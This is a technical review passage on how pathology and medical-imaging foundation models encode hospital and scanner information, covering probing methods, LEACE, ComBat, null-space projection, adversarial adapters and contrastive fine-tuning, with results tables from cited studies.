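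Henriksen, Skrede and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling clinical use of foundation models in histopathology*, used rescanned slides to measure site dependence in larger downstream networks. They trained these networks on the frozen features of eight foundation models to predict survival in colorectal cancer. The test set had 2,875 patients, each with one tissue section scanned on five machines in Norway and another prepared and scanned in Britain. A consistent network should make the same prediction from all of a patient's scans.

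They then trained new networks with two added penalties. One penalises differences in the network's internal features for the same spot of tissue on different scanners, while keeping the features of different patients apart. The other penalises differences in the final scores for the same section. Both apply only to the downstream network, so the foundation models' features do not change.

| Measure | Ordinary training | With the added penalties |
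|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a linear scanner probe on the frozen features | 98.6–100% | Unchanged, because the features are the same |
| Inconsistency of a patient's scores (relative standard deviation) | About 0.25–0.52 | Below 0.2 for all eight models, below 0.1 for six |
| Agreement on a patient's predicted class | About 80–93% | Above 95% for six models |

Models trained the ordinary way predicted different classes for two slides from the same patient in 7 to 20% of comparisons. Some of these disagreements may reflect real differences between the two tissue sections. But penalising scanner differences during training made the predictions much more consistent, which suggests that much of the inconsistency was technical. With the penalty, survival predictions were about as accurate as before or more accurate.

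The scanner probe's accuracy was also a poor indicator of which models would give inconsistent predictions. Hibou-L had the lowest probe accuracy (98.6%) and the most inconsistent survival predictions, but Phikon-v2 had the highest accuracy (100%) and the second most inconsistent predictions. When Henriksen and colleagues switched to predicting whether cancer had spread to the lymph nodes, Hibou-L became about as consistent as the best models under ordinary training, and UNI, whose survival predictions had been consistent, became one of the less consistent models. Dependence on the scanner therefore varies with the task and the downstream training as well as with the foundation model.

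### Earlier evidence from language models

By 2020, language researchers had shown that a network can encode information it does not need. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version, every training sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe still recovered tense from one network's features 82.8% of the time, compared with 82.9% after training on mixed tenses and 50% by chance.

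Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors the network started with. When it started from random vectors instead, the two figures fell to 63.1% and 63.8%. Ravichander and colleagues also built an artificial task in which the network compared the first letters of two strings, and inserted an irrelevant letter into half the strings at random. A probe detected the extra letter well above chance, although smaller networks encoded it less strongly.

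These experiments used networks already trained on a task, whereas many developers will later train classifiers on a frozen pathology model's features. Ravichander and colleagues accept that a probe is useful here, because it shows what information is available to those classifiers.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) proposed testing whether a model uses a property by removing that property from its representations. They trained a linear probe for the property, deleted the directions the probe used, and repeated this until no linear probe could do better than guessing the most common class. They then measured how accurately BERT, a language model, could still predict words, compared with about 94% before any deletion. Deleting directions can harm predictions whatever the directions encode, so they also deleted the same number of random directions as a control.

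| Deleted property | Probe accuracy before deletion | Directions deleted | Word accuracy after deletion | Word accuracy after random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

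A probe could find the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, yet deleting that information did no harm. Probe accuracy was lowest for grammatical relations, and deleting them had the largest effect, but deleting 738 random directions also ruins the model. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and importance was about 0.09. Six points are too few to rule out a relationship, so the individual comparisons with the random control are more convincing.

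The same test would work for site in pathology. To check whether an existing tumour classifier uses site information, the researcher would delete the site directions and pass the altered features to the classifier without retraining it. Sharma and Tapadiva retrained their classifier after the deletion, which instead tests whether a classifier can do without the deleted information.

Later work found the same gap between what probes can read and what affects the answer in image models. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer to count black shapes on a grid. They replaced the model's internal features for one image with those from an image with a different count, and checked whether the answer changed. In the last layers, probes could read the count from the tokens for individual shapes with over 90% accuracy, but replacing those tokens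 had no effect. In the middle layers, replacing them could change the answer even though probes recovered the count poorly.

The direction a probe finds may also differ from the one the model uses. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) broke down a language model's features into simpler components and switched some of them off. The components most aligned with a probe for truthfulness were not the most influential. Switching off components chosen partly by how strongly they were active changed the model's behaviour 17.6% of the time, nearly three times as often as when they were chosen by alignment alone.

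### Patient attributes in chest X-rays

Medical researchers met the same problem with race, sex and age. One study found that the features of networks trained to detect disease in chest X-rays could also predict a patient's race, and concluded that such networks were likely to use race in their decisions. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021) later repeated the test with several networks in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*. The table gives the AUROC for each racial group.

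| Network that produced the frozen features | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease network, all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Disease network, White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Network trained on everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Untrained network | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The photograph network was never trained on X-rays, so it could not have learned to use race for diagnosis, yet it scored about as well as the disease networks when probed for race. Glocker and colleagues conclude that a positive probe result is necessary but not sufficient to show that a model uses the information, and they compare the probe to a diagnostic test with perfect sensitivity and unknown specificity. Huang and Chang's results for middle layers suggest that the sensitivity is not perfect, since weakly decodable information can still affect the output.

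In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) changed how strongly a network encoded age and checked whether its predictions changed too. They trained each network to detect fluid around the lungs and gave it a second output for age. They could strengthen or weaken the age information in the features by adjusting the strength and direction of the training signal from the second output. They trained 125 networks on each of three datasets and measured unfairness by how much the error rates varied with age.

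Patients with and without the condition had similar ages in the balanced dataset, but their ages differed by an average of 11.2 years in the biased one. Among networks whose features predicted age about equally well, with an average error of 8.5 to 9.5 years, unfairness was 0.0016 after balanced training and 0.0384 after biased training, a 24-fold difference. This matches the two-feature example, in which the probe score stays the same and the outcome depends on the correlation in the training data.

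Stronger encoding can still make a model less fair when the correlation is present. In the biased dataset, networks that encoded age more strongly were less fair (rank correlation 0.67). In the balanced dataset, there was no significant relationship. This helps reconcile Brown and colleagues' findings with other work, cited in *SHORTKIT-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026), in which models that encoded demographic information more strongly tended to have larger performance gaps between groups.

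*SHORTKIT-ML* looks for shortcuts by testing whether a model's features reveal a sensitive attribute among patients with the same diagnosis. This test can confuse decodability with use. A tumour classifier that gave site no weight would still count as having a shortcut if its frozen features revealed the hospital within each class.

### The dispute over whether encoding site is a fault

De Jong and colleagues consider the objection that a faithful model should represent site. Self-supervised training rewards a model for capturing systematic differences between images, and slides from different hospitals look different. On this view, whoever adapts the model or builds the downstream classifier should remove the influence of site.

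They reply that probably nobody can remove the site information afterwards without bias, because site and biology are entangled. They give two reasons, which need different remedies. First, the directions that encode site are probably not exactly at right angles to those that encode biology, so suppressing one affects the other. Second, hospitals treat different patients, so medically important properties such as cancer risk will correlate with site regardless of how features are arranged in the model.

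Some evidence suggests that the directions encoding the scanner overlap little with those needed for prediction. In Sharma and Tapadiva's blood-cell models, only 3 to 16% of the variation that distinguished cell types lay in the three scanner directions, and removing those directions did not reduce performance on the training dataset. Henriksen and colleagues made predictions much more consistent without changing the foundation models, but they needed slides scanned on several machines, and too strong a penalty reduced accuracy. The best penalty strength ranged from 7.5 to 150 across models and tasks, so each developer would probably have to find it again.

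Differences between patients are harder to address. In TCGA-LUSC-5, most of the stage IIIB tumours came from Indivumed. A stage classifier trained on those slides could gain accuracy by recognising Indivumed's stain, even if the foundation model encoded stain and tumour in perfectly separate directions. To prevent this, the developer would need stage IIIB slides from other hospitals. A foundation model that ignored the stain would also remove this shortcut, but it could not, and should not, remove real biological differences between the hospitals' patients.

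De Jong and colleagues also ask whether high cancer-type accuracy depends on recognising the centre. In their data, it cannot depend much on this, because a classifier given only the centre would predict the right cancer type at most 25% of the time, far less often than the foundation models did.

A model that encodes site can still be useful, because a careful developer can often keep a classifier from using site in its predictions. But every developer who builds on the model has to take that care, which is harder for the many who will have slides from only one or two hospitals. If two models recognise disease equally well, the one whose features are less affected by site is the better choice.

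## Low scores and attempts to remove site information

To get features less affected by site, a developer can choose a model with a low site-probe score or alter an existing model's features until the score falls. Either way, the features may still contain site information when the score is low, because an ordinary linear probe detects only one kind of difference between hospitals.

### What a score near chance establishes

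Whether a linear probe can recover site information depends on whether the hospitals' average feature vectors differ. *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) proves that if every class (here, every site) has the same mean feature vector, no linear predictor can achieve a lower average loss than the best constant predictor, which gives the same probabilities for every image. This holds for any convex loss. Conversely, if no linear predictor can beat the best constant predictor on cross-entropy loss, the means must be equal.

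One half of the proof assumes that all hospitals have the same mean vector. A linear predictor's average output over a hospital's patches equals its output for that hospital's mean vector. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex loss is never lower than the loss at the average output, so replacing every patch with its hospital's mean never increases the loss. Because the means are equal, every patch then gets the same prediction, so the original loss cannot be lower than that of the best constant predictor.

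The other half starts from the best constant predictor for cross-entropy, which gives each site *k* a probability equal to its share of the patches, $\pi_k$. Averaging the probe's gradient over all patches gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_k} = \pi_k(\mu-\mu_k),$$

where $\mu_k$ is the site's mean feature vector and $\mu$ the overall mean. If any site's mean differs from the overall mean, this gradient is not zero, and a small change in the weights will lower the loss.

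Two hospitals can have the same feature means and still be easy to tell apart. Suppose they supply equal numbers of patches, and one feature follows a bell curve around 0 at both. The standard deviation is 1 at the first hospital and 3 at the second, perhaps because the second hospital's staining varies more from day to day. The best logistic regression on this feature gives every patch a 50% probability of coming from either hospital. But the two curves have equal height at 1.57 from zero, and a rule that assigns every patch beyond that distance to the second hospital is right 74% of the time (88% for patches from the first hospital and 60% for patches from the second). A network with one hidden layer can learn this rule, because the absolute value of *x* is ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*).

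Even a linear rule can beat chance on accuracy. Assigning values above 1.57 to the second hospital and the rest to the first is correct 62% of the time. Logistic regression does not find this rule because it minimises cross-entropy, and the theorem concerns loss, not accuracy.

A near-chance score from a linear probe is evidence of little more than that the hospitals' mean vectors are close together. With a small test set, even that evidence is weak. If a five-site probe is correct for 22% of 63 test patients, the 95% margin of error is about 10 points, so its true accuracy could be above 30%.

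### Other reasons for a low score

The probe may also have missed a difference in means, for instance because it was trained on too few slides. A researcher can check for this by training the probe on a quarter, half and all of the training slides. If accuracy still rises from half to all of the slides, more slides would probably raise it further.

A score can also be low because the probe was applied to the wrong layer. On ABIDE-II, Rahbar measured a chance-corrected site score of 0.90 at the second stage of the CT-pretrained brain model and 0.79 at the last. A low score at a network's last stage would not show that a segmentation tool is free of site information if the tool also uses earlier stages.

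A strong penalty on the weights has a less obvious effect. As λ grows, the weights for site *k* approach

$$w_k \approx \frac{\pi_k}{\lambda}(\mu_k-\mu).$$

The probe then behaves much like a nearest-centroid classifier. It relies on the largest differences between the means, including accidental ones, and gives little weight to differences that are small but consistent. In the earlier example with four patches described by cell density and stain, it would misclassify two of the four, although stain separates the hospitals perfectly.

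A useful check is to add a small artificial shift to the feature vectors of half the patients and train the probe to tell the two halves apart. The smallest shift it can detect shows how large a hospital difference the experiment could have missed. If the probe cannot detect even a large shift, the set-up is at fault.

### Normalising the stain

The oldest way to remove site information is to change the image before the model processes it. Reinhard normalisation shifts and scales each colour channel so that its average and spread match those of a target image. Macenko normalisation estimates the colours of the two stains in a patch and replaces them with those of the target.

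Kömen and colleagues tried both methods, using the average of 500 random TCGA-LUSC-5 patches as the target, and then extracted the features again. Site accuracy fell for every model, but for most models linear probes still scored over 80% on TCGA-LUSC-5 (down from over 90%) and over 97% on CAMELYON16 (down from almost 100%). The nearest-neighbour and nearest-centroid classifiers lost more accuracy than the linear probe. Kömen and colleagues infer that normalisation removes the dominant part of the signature and leaves subtler parts that a linear probe can still use. This is plausible, because recolouring a patch does not undo differences in focus, compression or section thickness.

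Normalisation also did little to improve the accuracy of tumour classifiers at new hospitals. In *Mitigating Batch Effects in Histopathology via Language-Mediated Robust Embedding Generation*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on data from some hospitals and tested them on data from others. Macenko normalisation slightly improved accuracy for some foundation models and slightly reduced it for others.

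They propose a more radical alternative. A language model that accepts images describes the cells and tissue, with instructions to ignore colour and brightness, and a second model turns the text into a feature vector. A linear probe identified the hospital from these vectors with 62% accuracy on CAMELYON16, compared with more than 99% for every pathology foundation model tested. On unseen hospitals, the AUROC for tumour was slightly lower than the other models' on CAMELYON16 (0.97 against 0.98 to 0.99) but the highest on lung slides (0.89). Each patch's vector is a weighted average of descriptions of a few groups of patches on its slide, so part of the drop in site accuracy may come from a general loss of detail.

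### Correcting the feature vectors

Other methods leave the image and the model alone and adjust the stored vectors. ComBat, which researchers first developed for gene-expression data, estimates how each hospital changes the average and spread of every feature, and then reverses the change. For feature *j* of patient *i* at site *s*, the corrected value is

$$x^{*}_{ij} = m_{ij} + \frac{x_{ij}-m_{ij}-\gamma_{sj}}{\delta_{sj}}.$$

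Here $m_{ij}$ is the value expected from the patient's age, diagnosis or other properties the researcher wants to keep, $\gamma_{sj}$ is the site's shift, and $\delta_{sj}$ is its effect on the spread. For sites with few patients, ComBat pulls the estimates for individual features towards the site's typical values.

In the example with standard deviations of 1 and 3, ComBat would remove the difference by equalising the spreads. It does not correct how features vary together. If two features have a correlation of 0.8 at one hospital and −0.8 at another, with the same means and spreads, a rule based on whether they have the same sign identifies the hospital correctly about 80% of the time.

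ComBat also needs a group of patients from every hospital it corrects, so it cannot process a single slide from a new hospital. To preserve information about the diagnosis, it must be given each patient's diagnosis, and supplying the test patients' diagnoses can inflate the later diagnostic score.

Iterative null-space projection, the method behind amnesic probing, instead deletes the directions that a linear site classifier uses, then retrains the classifier and repeats. For a classifier with weights *W*, each deletion is

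$$x \leftarrow x - W^{\top}(WW^{\top})^{+}Wx,$$

where the superscript + denotes a pseudoinverse, which works even when the rows of *W* overlap. Rahbar tried up to 12 rounds.

LEACE, the method that Belrose and colleagues derived from their theorem, needs only one pass:

$$r(x) = x - A^{+}PA(x-\mu).$$

The matrix *A* rescales and rotates the features so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance. *P* then picks out the directions in which the site means differ, and $A^{+}$ converts that part back to the original scale so that it can be subtracted. With *K* sites, LEACE deletes at most *K* − 1 directions. Among all corrections of this form that equalise the means, it changes the vectors least in mean squared distance.

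*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a linear probe trained and tested on the data used to fit LEACE must have an AUROC of exactly 0.5, so that score is not evidence about new patients. For new patients, the hospitals' feature means will still differ slightly. The remaining squared difference grows with the ratio of features to samples, which is high for 1,536 features and 126 slides.

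### What deletion cost in brain scans

Rahbar applied null-space projection and ComBat to the last stage of a frozen brain-MRI model. Projection lowered the chance-corrected site score from 0.94 to 0.066, and ComBat lowered it to 0.000. The zero is weaker evidence that ComBat removed site information if ComBat used everyone's data, including the test group's. ComBat would then match each hospital's overall mean to the others', so if a hospital's training group were slightly above that mean, its test group would have to be slightly below it. A probe trained on the first group tends to score worse than chance on the second, and Rahbar's formula converts scores below chance to zero.

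Rahbar then predicted each person's sex at a hospital left out of training. Balanced accuracy was 0.580 with the original features, 0.626 after projection and 0.616 after ComBat, but neither gain was statistically significant. For autism diagnosis, which is tied to site in these data, ComBat did better than projection because it preserves information about the diagnosis while adjusting for site.

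Deletion did much more damage to segmentation, the task of labelling every point in a scan with its brain structure. Rahbar trained a decoder to convert the frozen features into a map of these structures, then deleted the site directions as scans passed through the network. Rahbar measured accuracy on held-out hospitals by Dice overlap, which is 1 when the predicted and reference maps match perfectly. Deleting site directions only at the last stage barely changed the overlap. Deleting them at all five stages cut it from 0.84 to 0.18, while deleting the same number of random directions left it at 0.83.

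| Structure | Dice before deletion | Dice after deletion at all five stages |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebral white matter | 0.892 | 0.788 |
| Cerebral cortex | 0.830 | 0.651 |
| Brainstem | 0.923 | 0.155 |
| Thalamus | 0.884 | 0.040 |
| Putamen | 0.885 | 0.031 |

Rahbar concludes that the directions that encode site also encode anatomy, but deleting random directions is a rather weak control. If most of the variation lies in a few directions, random deletion will mostly miss them, whereas a site classifier may well rely on them. A stricter control would delete directions that vary as much but do not reveal the site. The decoder was also trained on the original features, and one trained on the altered features might recover some of the lost performance.

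The deletion also had little room to improve the score. Before it, a decoder trained on only two hospitals already reached 0.84 on the others, even though the features strongly encoded site.

### When hospitals treat different diseases

Equalising the hospitals' means can do harm if their patients differ. If 83% of hospital A's patches show tumour but only 17% of B's do, and tumour raises a feature by an amount *d* at both, the feature's mean will be higher at A for a purely medical reason. To make the means equal while keeping the tumour effect, a correction has to raise the feature in B's patches by about two-thirds of *d* relative to A's.

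Normal tissue from B now has a higher value than normal tissue from A, so a probe trained only on normal patches can separate the hospitals. The tumour classifier also gets worse, because most tumour patches come from A and most normal ones from B, and the gap between these two groups has shrunk from *d* to 0.33*d*.

He and colleagues proved that this conflict is unavoidable for linear methods. If the diagnosis and the attribute to be removed are associated, any correction that equalises the attribute's means both overall and within each diagnosis also removes the linear signal for the diagnosis. They tested the consequences on 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand, where the diagnosis was a collapsed lung and the attribute was a chest tube. The lung had collapsed in 88% of images with a tube and 11% of those without.

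The diagnosis alone predicts the presence of the tube with an AUROC of about 0.89. After LEACE, classifiers could still detect the tube among images with the same diagnosis, even though classifiers given only the features scored below 0.89 overall, which could be mistaken for success. He and colleagues therefore adapted LEACE to equalise the means within each diagnosis. This recovered most of the diagnostic performance lost to LEACE, without leaving appreciably more information about the tube within a diagnosis.

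A site probe can also beat chance from the disease alone when hospitals treat different diseases. In that case, a developer can force the overall score down to chance only by damaging the disease signal or hiding site information within each diagnosis, so the score within a diagnosis is the better target.

### Training an adapter against a hospital classifier

Adversarial methods learn the correction by training it against a classifier that predicts the site. *Hospital-Specific Bias in Patch-Based Pathology Models* (Mengliang Zhang, 2025) places a small trainable network, the adapter, after the frozen model. One classifier predicts the disease from the adapter's output, and another predicts the hospital. Both classifiers learn in the ordinary way, but a gradient reversal layer flips the sign of the hospital classifier's gradient before it reaches the adapter. Training therefore changes the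 adapter to make the disease easier to predict and the hospital harder to predict. After training, the hospital classifier is no longer needed.

Zhang used 20 breast cancer slides from each of four TCGA hospitals, all from White women aged 60 to 79, and two cancer types. The classifiers had two hidden layers, and patches from the same slide stayed in the same fold. These are the accuracies for six of the 11 models:

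| Model | Hospital, before | Hospital, after | Disease, before | Disease, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNI | 78% | 22% | 93% | 93% |
| Virchow | 71% | 18% | 91% | 91% |
| GigaPath | 68% | 24% | 92% | 92% |
| H-optimus-0 | 81% | 34% | 91% | 92% |
| Phikon | 85% | 45% | 85% | 88% |
| Phikon-v2 | 92% | 48% | 87% | 86% |

Guessing among four equally common hospitals would be right 25% of the time. Disease accuracy hardly changed, but the task was easier than usual because Zhang kept only patches that another model, CONCH, had confidently assigned the slide's diagnosis.

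The hospital figures are harder to trust because Zhang does not specify whether a newly trained classifier produced the second set. For another model, MUSK, the hospital AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.50, with a standard deviation of 0.00 across the five folds. A classifier that gives every patch the same answer would produce this result even if the features still contained plenty of site information.

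Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, showed that the training classifier's accuracy can understate how much information remains in a model. They trained a text model against a classifier that predicted a personal attribute of the writer. After 50 rounds, that classifier's accuracy was 49.0%, about the same as guessing. They then froze the text model and trained a new classifier with the same architecture on the same data, and it reached 56.0%.

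The first classifier had to keep adjusting because the text model changed at every step to defeat its current weights. Once the text model stopped changing, a new classifier could learn to use the information that was left. In general, when training pushes a probe's score down, a low score shows that the training worked against that probe, but the information may remain in a form that another classifier can use.

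Evidence on unseen hospitals is mixed. Zhang (2026) reports in *Quantifying and Mitigating Hospital Domain Bias in Pathology Foundation Models* that the adapter maintains or improves disease classification, particularly on data from outside the training hospitals. Zhang, Wu and colleagues found that a similar adversarial method generally made tumour classification worse.

Nguyen and Ho (2026), in *fmMAP*, avoid the competition by using a supervised version of UMAP to move the vectors into a new space that emphasises biological classes. Across eight foundation models, this lowered the average balanced accuracy for site and raised it for tissue type to more than 96%. All eight also became robust according to the robustness index. A space built around known tissue labels should separate those tissues well, but it may have lost information needed for other tasks, such as predicting survival.

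### Fine-tuning the model on matched images

Changing the foundation model itself has given the most encouraging results so far. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (July 2026) and *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (November 2026) both did this. Only the November paper describes its training method, and it gives full details.

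The November method trains on PLISM's matched images. Each training step takes two combinations of stain and scanner and 900 locations in the tissue. For each tile from the first combination, the model has to pick out the tile from the same location among all 900 tiles from the second. Leaving out some extra weights for similar tissue, the loss is

$$-\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{900}e^{s_{ij}/\tau}},$$

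where $s_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity between tile *i* in the first combination and tile *j* in the second, and τ is 0.07. If the matching tile has a similarity of 0.9 and all the others 0.5, the model gives the right tile a probability of only 25%. If the others fall to 0.3, this rises to 85%.

All 900 candidates share one stain and one scanner, so the model has to use the tissue to find the match. Training changes only small added matrices, less than 5% of the model's parameters, and the best versions appeared after 100 to 200 steps.

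The table shows the average PathoROB robustness index and one measure of diagnostic performance from each paper. The Patho-Bench score averages several metrics over 63 slide-level tasks, and the CPTAC score is the average AUROC over 38.

| Model | Index (July) | Patho-Bench (July) | Index (November) | CPTAC (November) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.47 → 0.81 | 54.1 → 55.8 | 0.47 → 0.84 | 0.649 → 0.687 |
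| Midnight-12k | 0.76 → 0.92 | 54.6 → 58.0 | 0.76 → 0.91 | 0.664 → 0.690 |
| UNI2-h | 0.76 → 0.91 | 55.6 → 57.3 | 0.76 → 0.91 | 0.675 → 0.698 |
| H-optimus-0 | 0.81 → 0.92 | 54.4 → 56.8 | 0.80 → 0.91 | 0.673 → 0.690 |
| Virchow2 | 0.86 → 0.92 | 55.4 → 56.8 | 0.86 → 0.91 | 0.679 → 0.688 |

The November paper cautions that its gain in the index is not an independent finding, because the index was also used to choose which version of each model to keep. The diagnostic gains do not have this problem. Though modest, they suggest that a model can be made less sensitive to site without becoming worse at recognising disease.

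In the November tests, accuracy on a set of TCGA images fell in 20 of 21 comparisons, by an average of 5 points in those 20. The models may have lost a shortcut that helped only within TCGA, or they may have lost real biological information, and the experiments cannot show which. The probabilities from classifiers built on the features also became less reliable on average for four of the seven models.

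The July paper has the better test on new hospitals. It grouped Phikon-v2's vectors from five Dutch centres into clusters and compared the clusters with the labels, using a measure that is about 0 for unrelated groupings and 1 for identical ones. Fine-tuning reduced agreement with the medical centre from 0.46 to 0.01 and raised agreement with tumour status from 0.00 to 0.67. None of the five centres had supplied images for the fine-tuning.

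A linear probe might still identify the centre after fine-tuning, because it can use differences too small to affect the clusters. The July paper also suggests that corrections applied only to the final features cannot fully remove the scanner's effect, because fine-tuning changed many layers of the network. This is an inference from how the layers behaved, and the paper includes no direct comparison with ComBat or LEACE.

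Matched images may not be essential for reducing site information. In *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features*, Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues (2026) trained a small adapter using heavily altered copies of images. They found fewer signs of dataset-specific information afterwards, but claim only that the features may be more robust.

### How to test features after removal

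A fair test requires a new probe, trained after the correction is final and on patients not used to fit it. He and colleagues split the patients in each training fold, using 80% to fit the correction and 20% to train classifiers to recover the attribute. They scored these classifiers on a separate test fold. They used a nonlinear network as well as logistic regression, because equalising the means does not remove differences in spread and correlation. Testing within each diagnosis also checks for information that the overall score can hide.

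The researcher should report the diagnostic score from the same altered features next to the site score, because a correction that replaced every vector with zeros would reduce any site probe to chance but also remove all diagnostic information. For methods that delete directions, the researcher should also compare the results with those from deleting the same number of random directions.

Unseen hospitals require two tests. The first checks whether the correction works on hospitals it was not fitted to. A researcher might fit it on hospitals A, B and C, apply it unchanged to D and E, and train a new probe to tell D from E. The probe needs labelled patients from D and E, but the correction must not be fitted to any of them.

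The second question is whether a diagnostic classifier trained on the corrected features from hospitals A, B and C becomes more accurate at D and E. If it does, the correction is useful even if the new probe can still predict the hospital. If the site score falls sharply but accuracy at new hospitals stays the same, as roughly happened with Rahbar's sex predictions, there is little reason to prefer the altered features.
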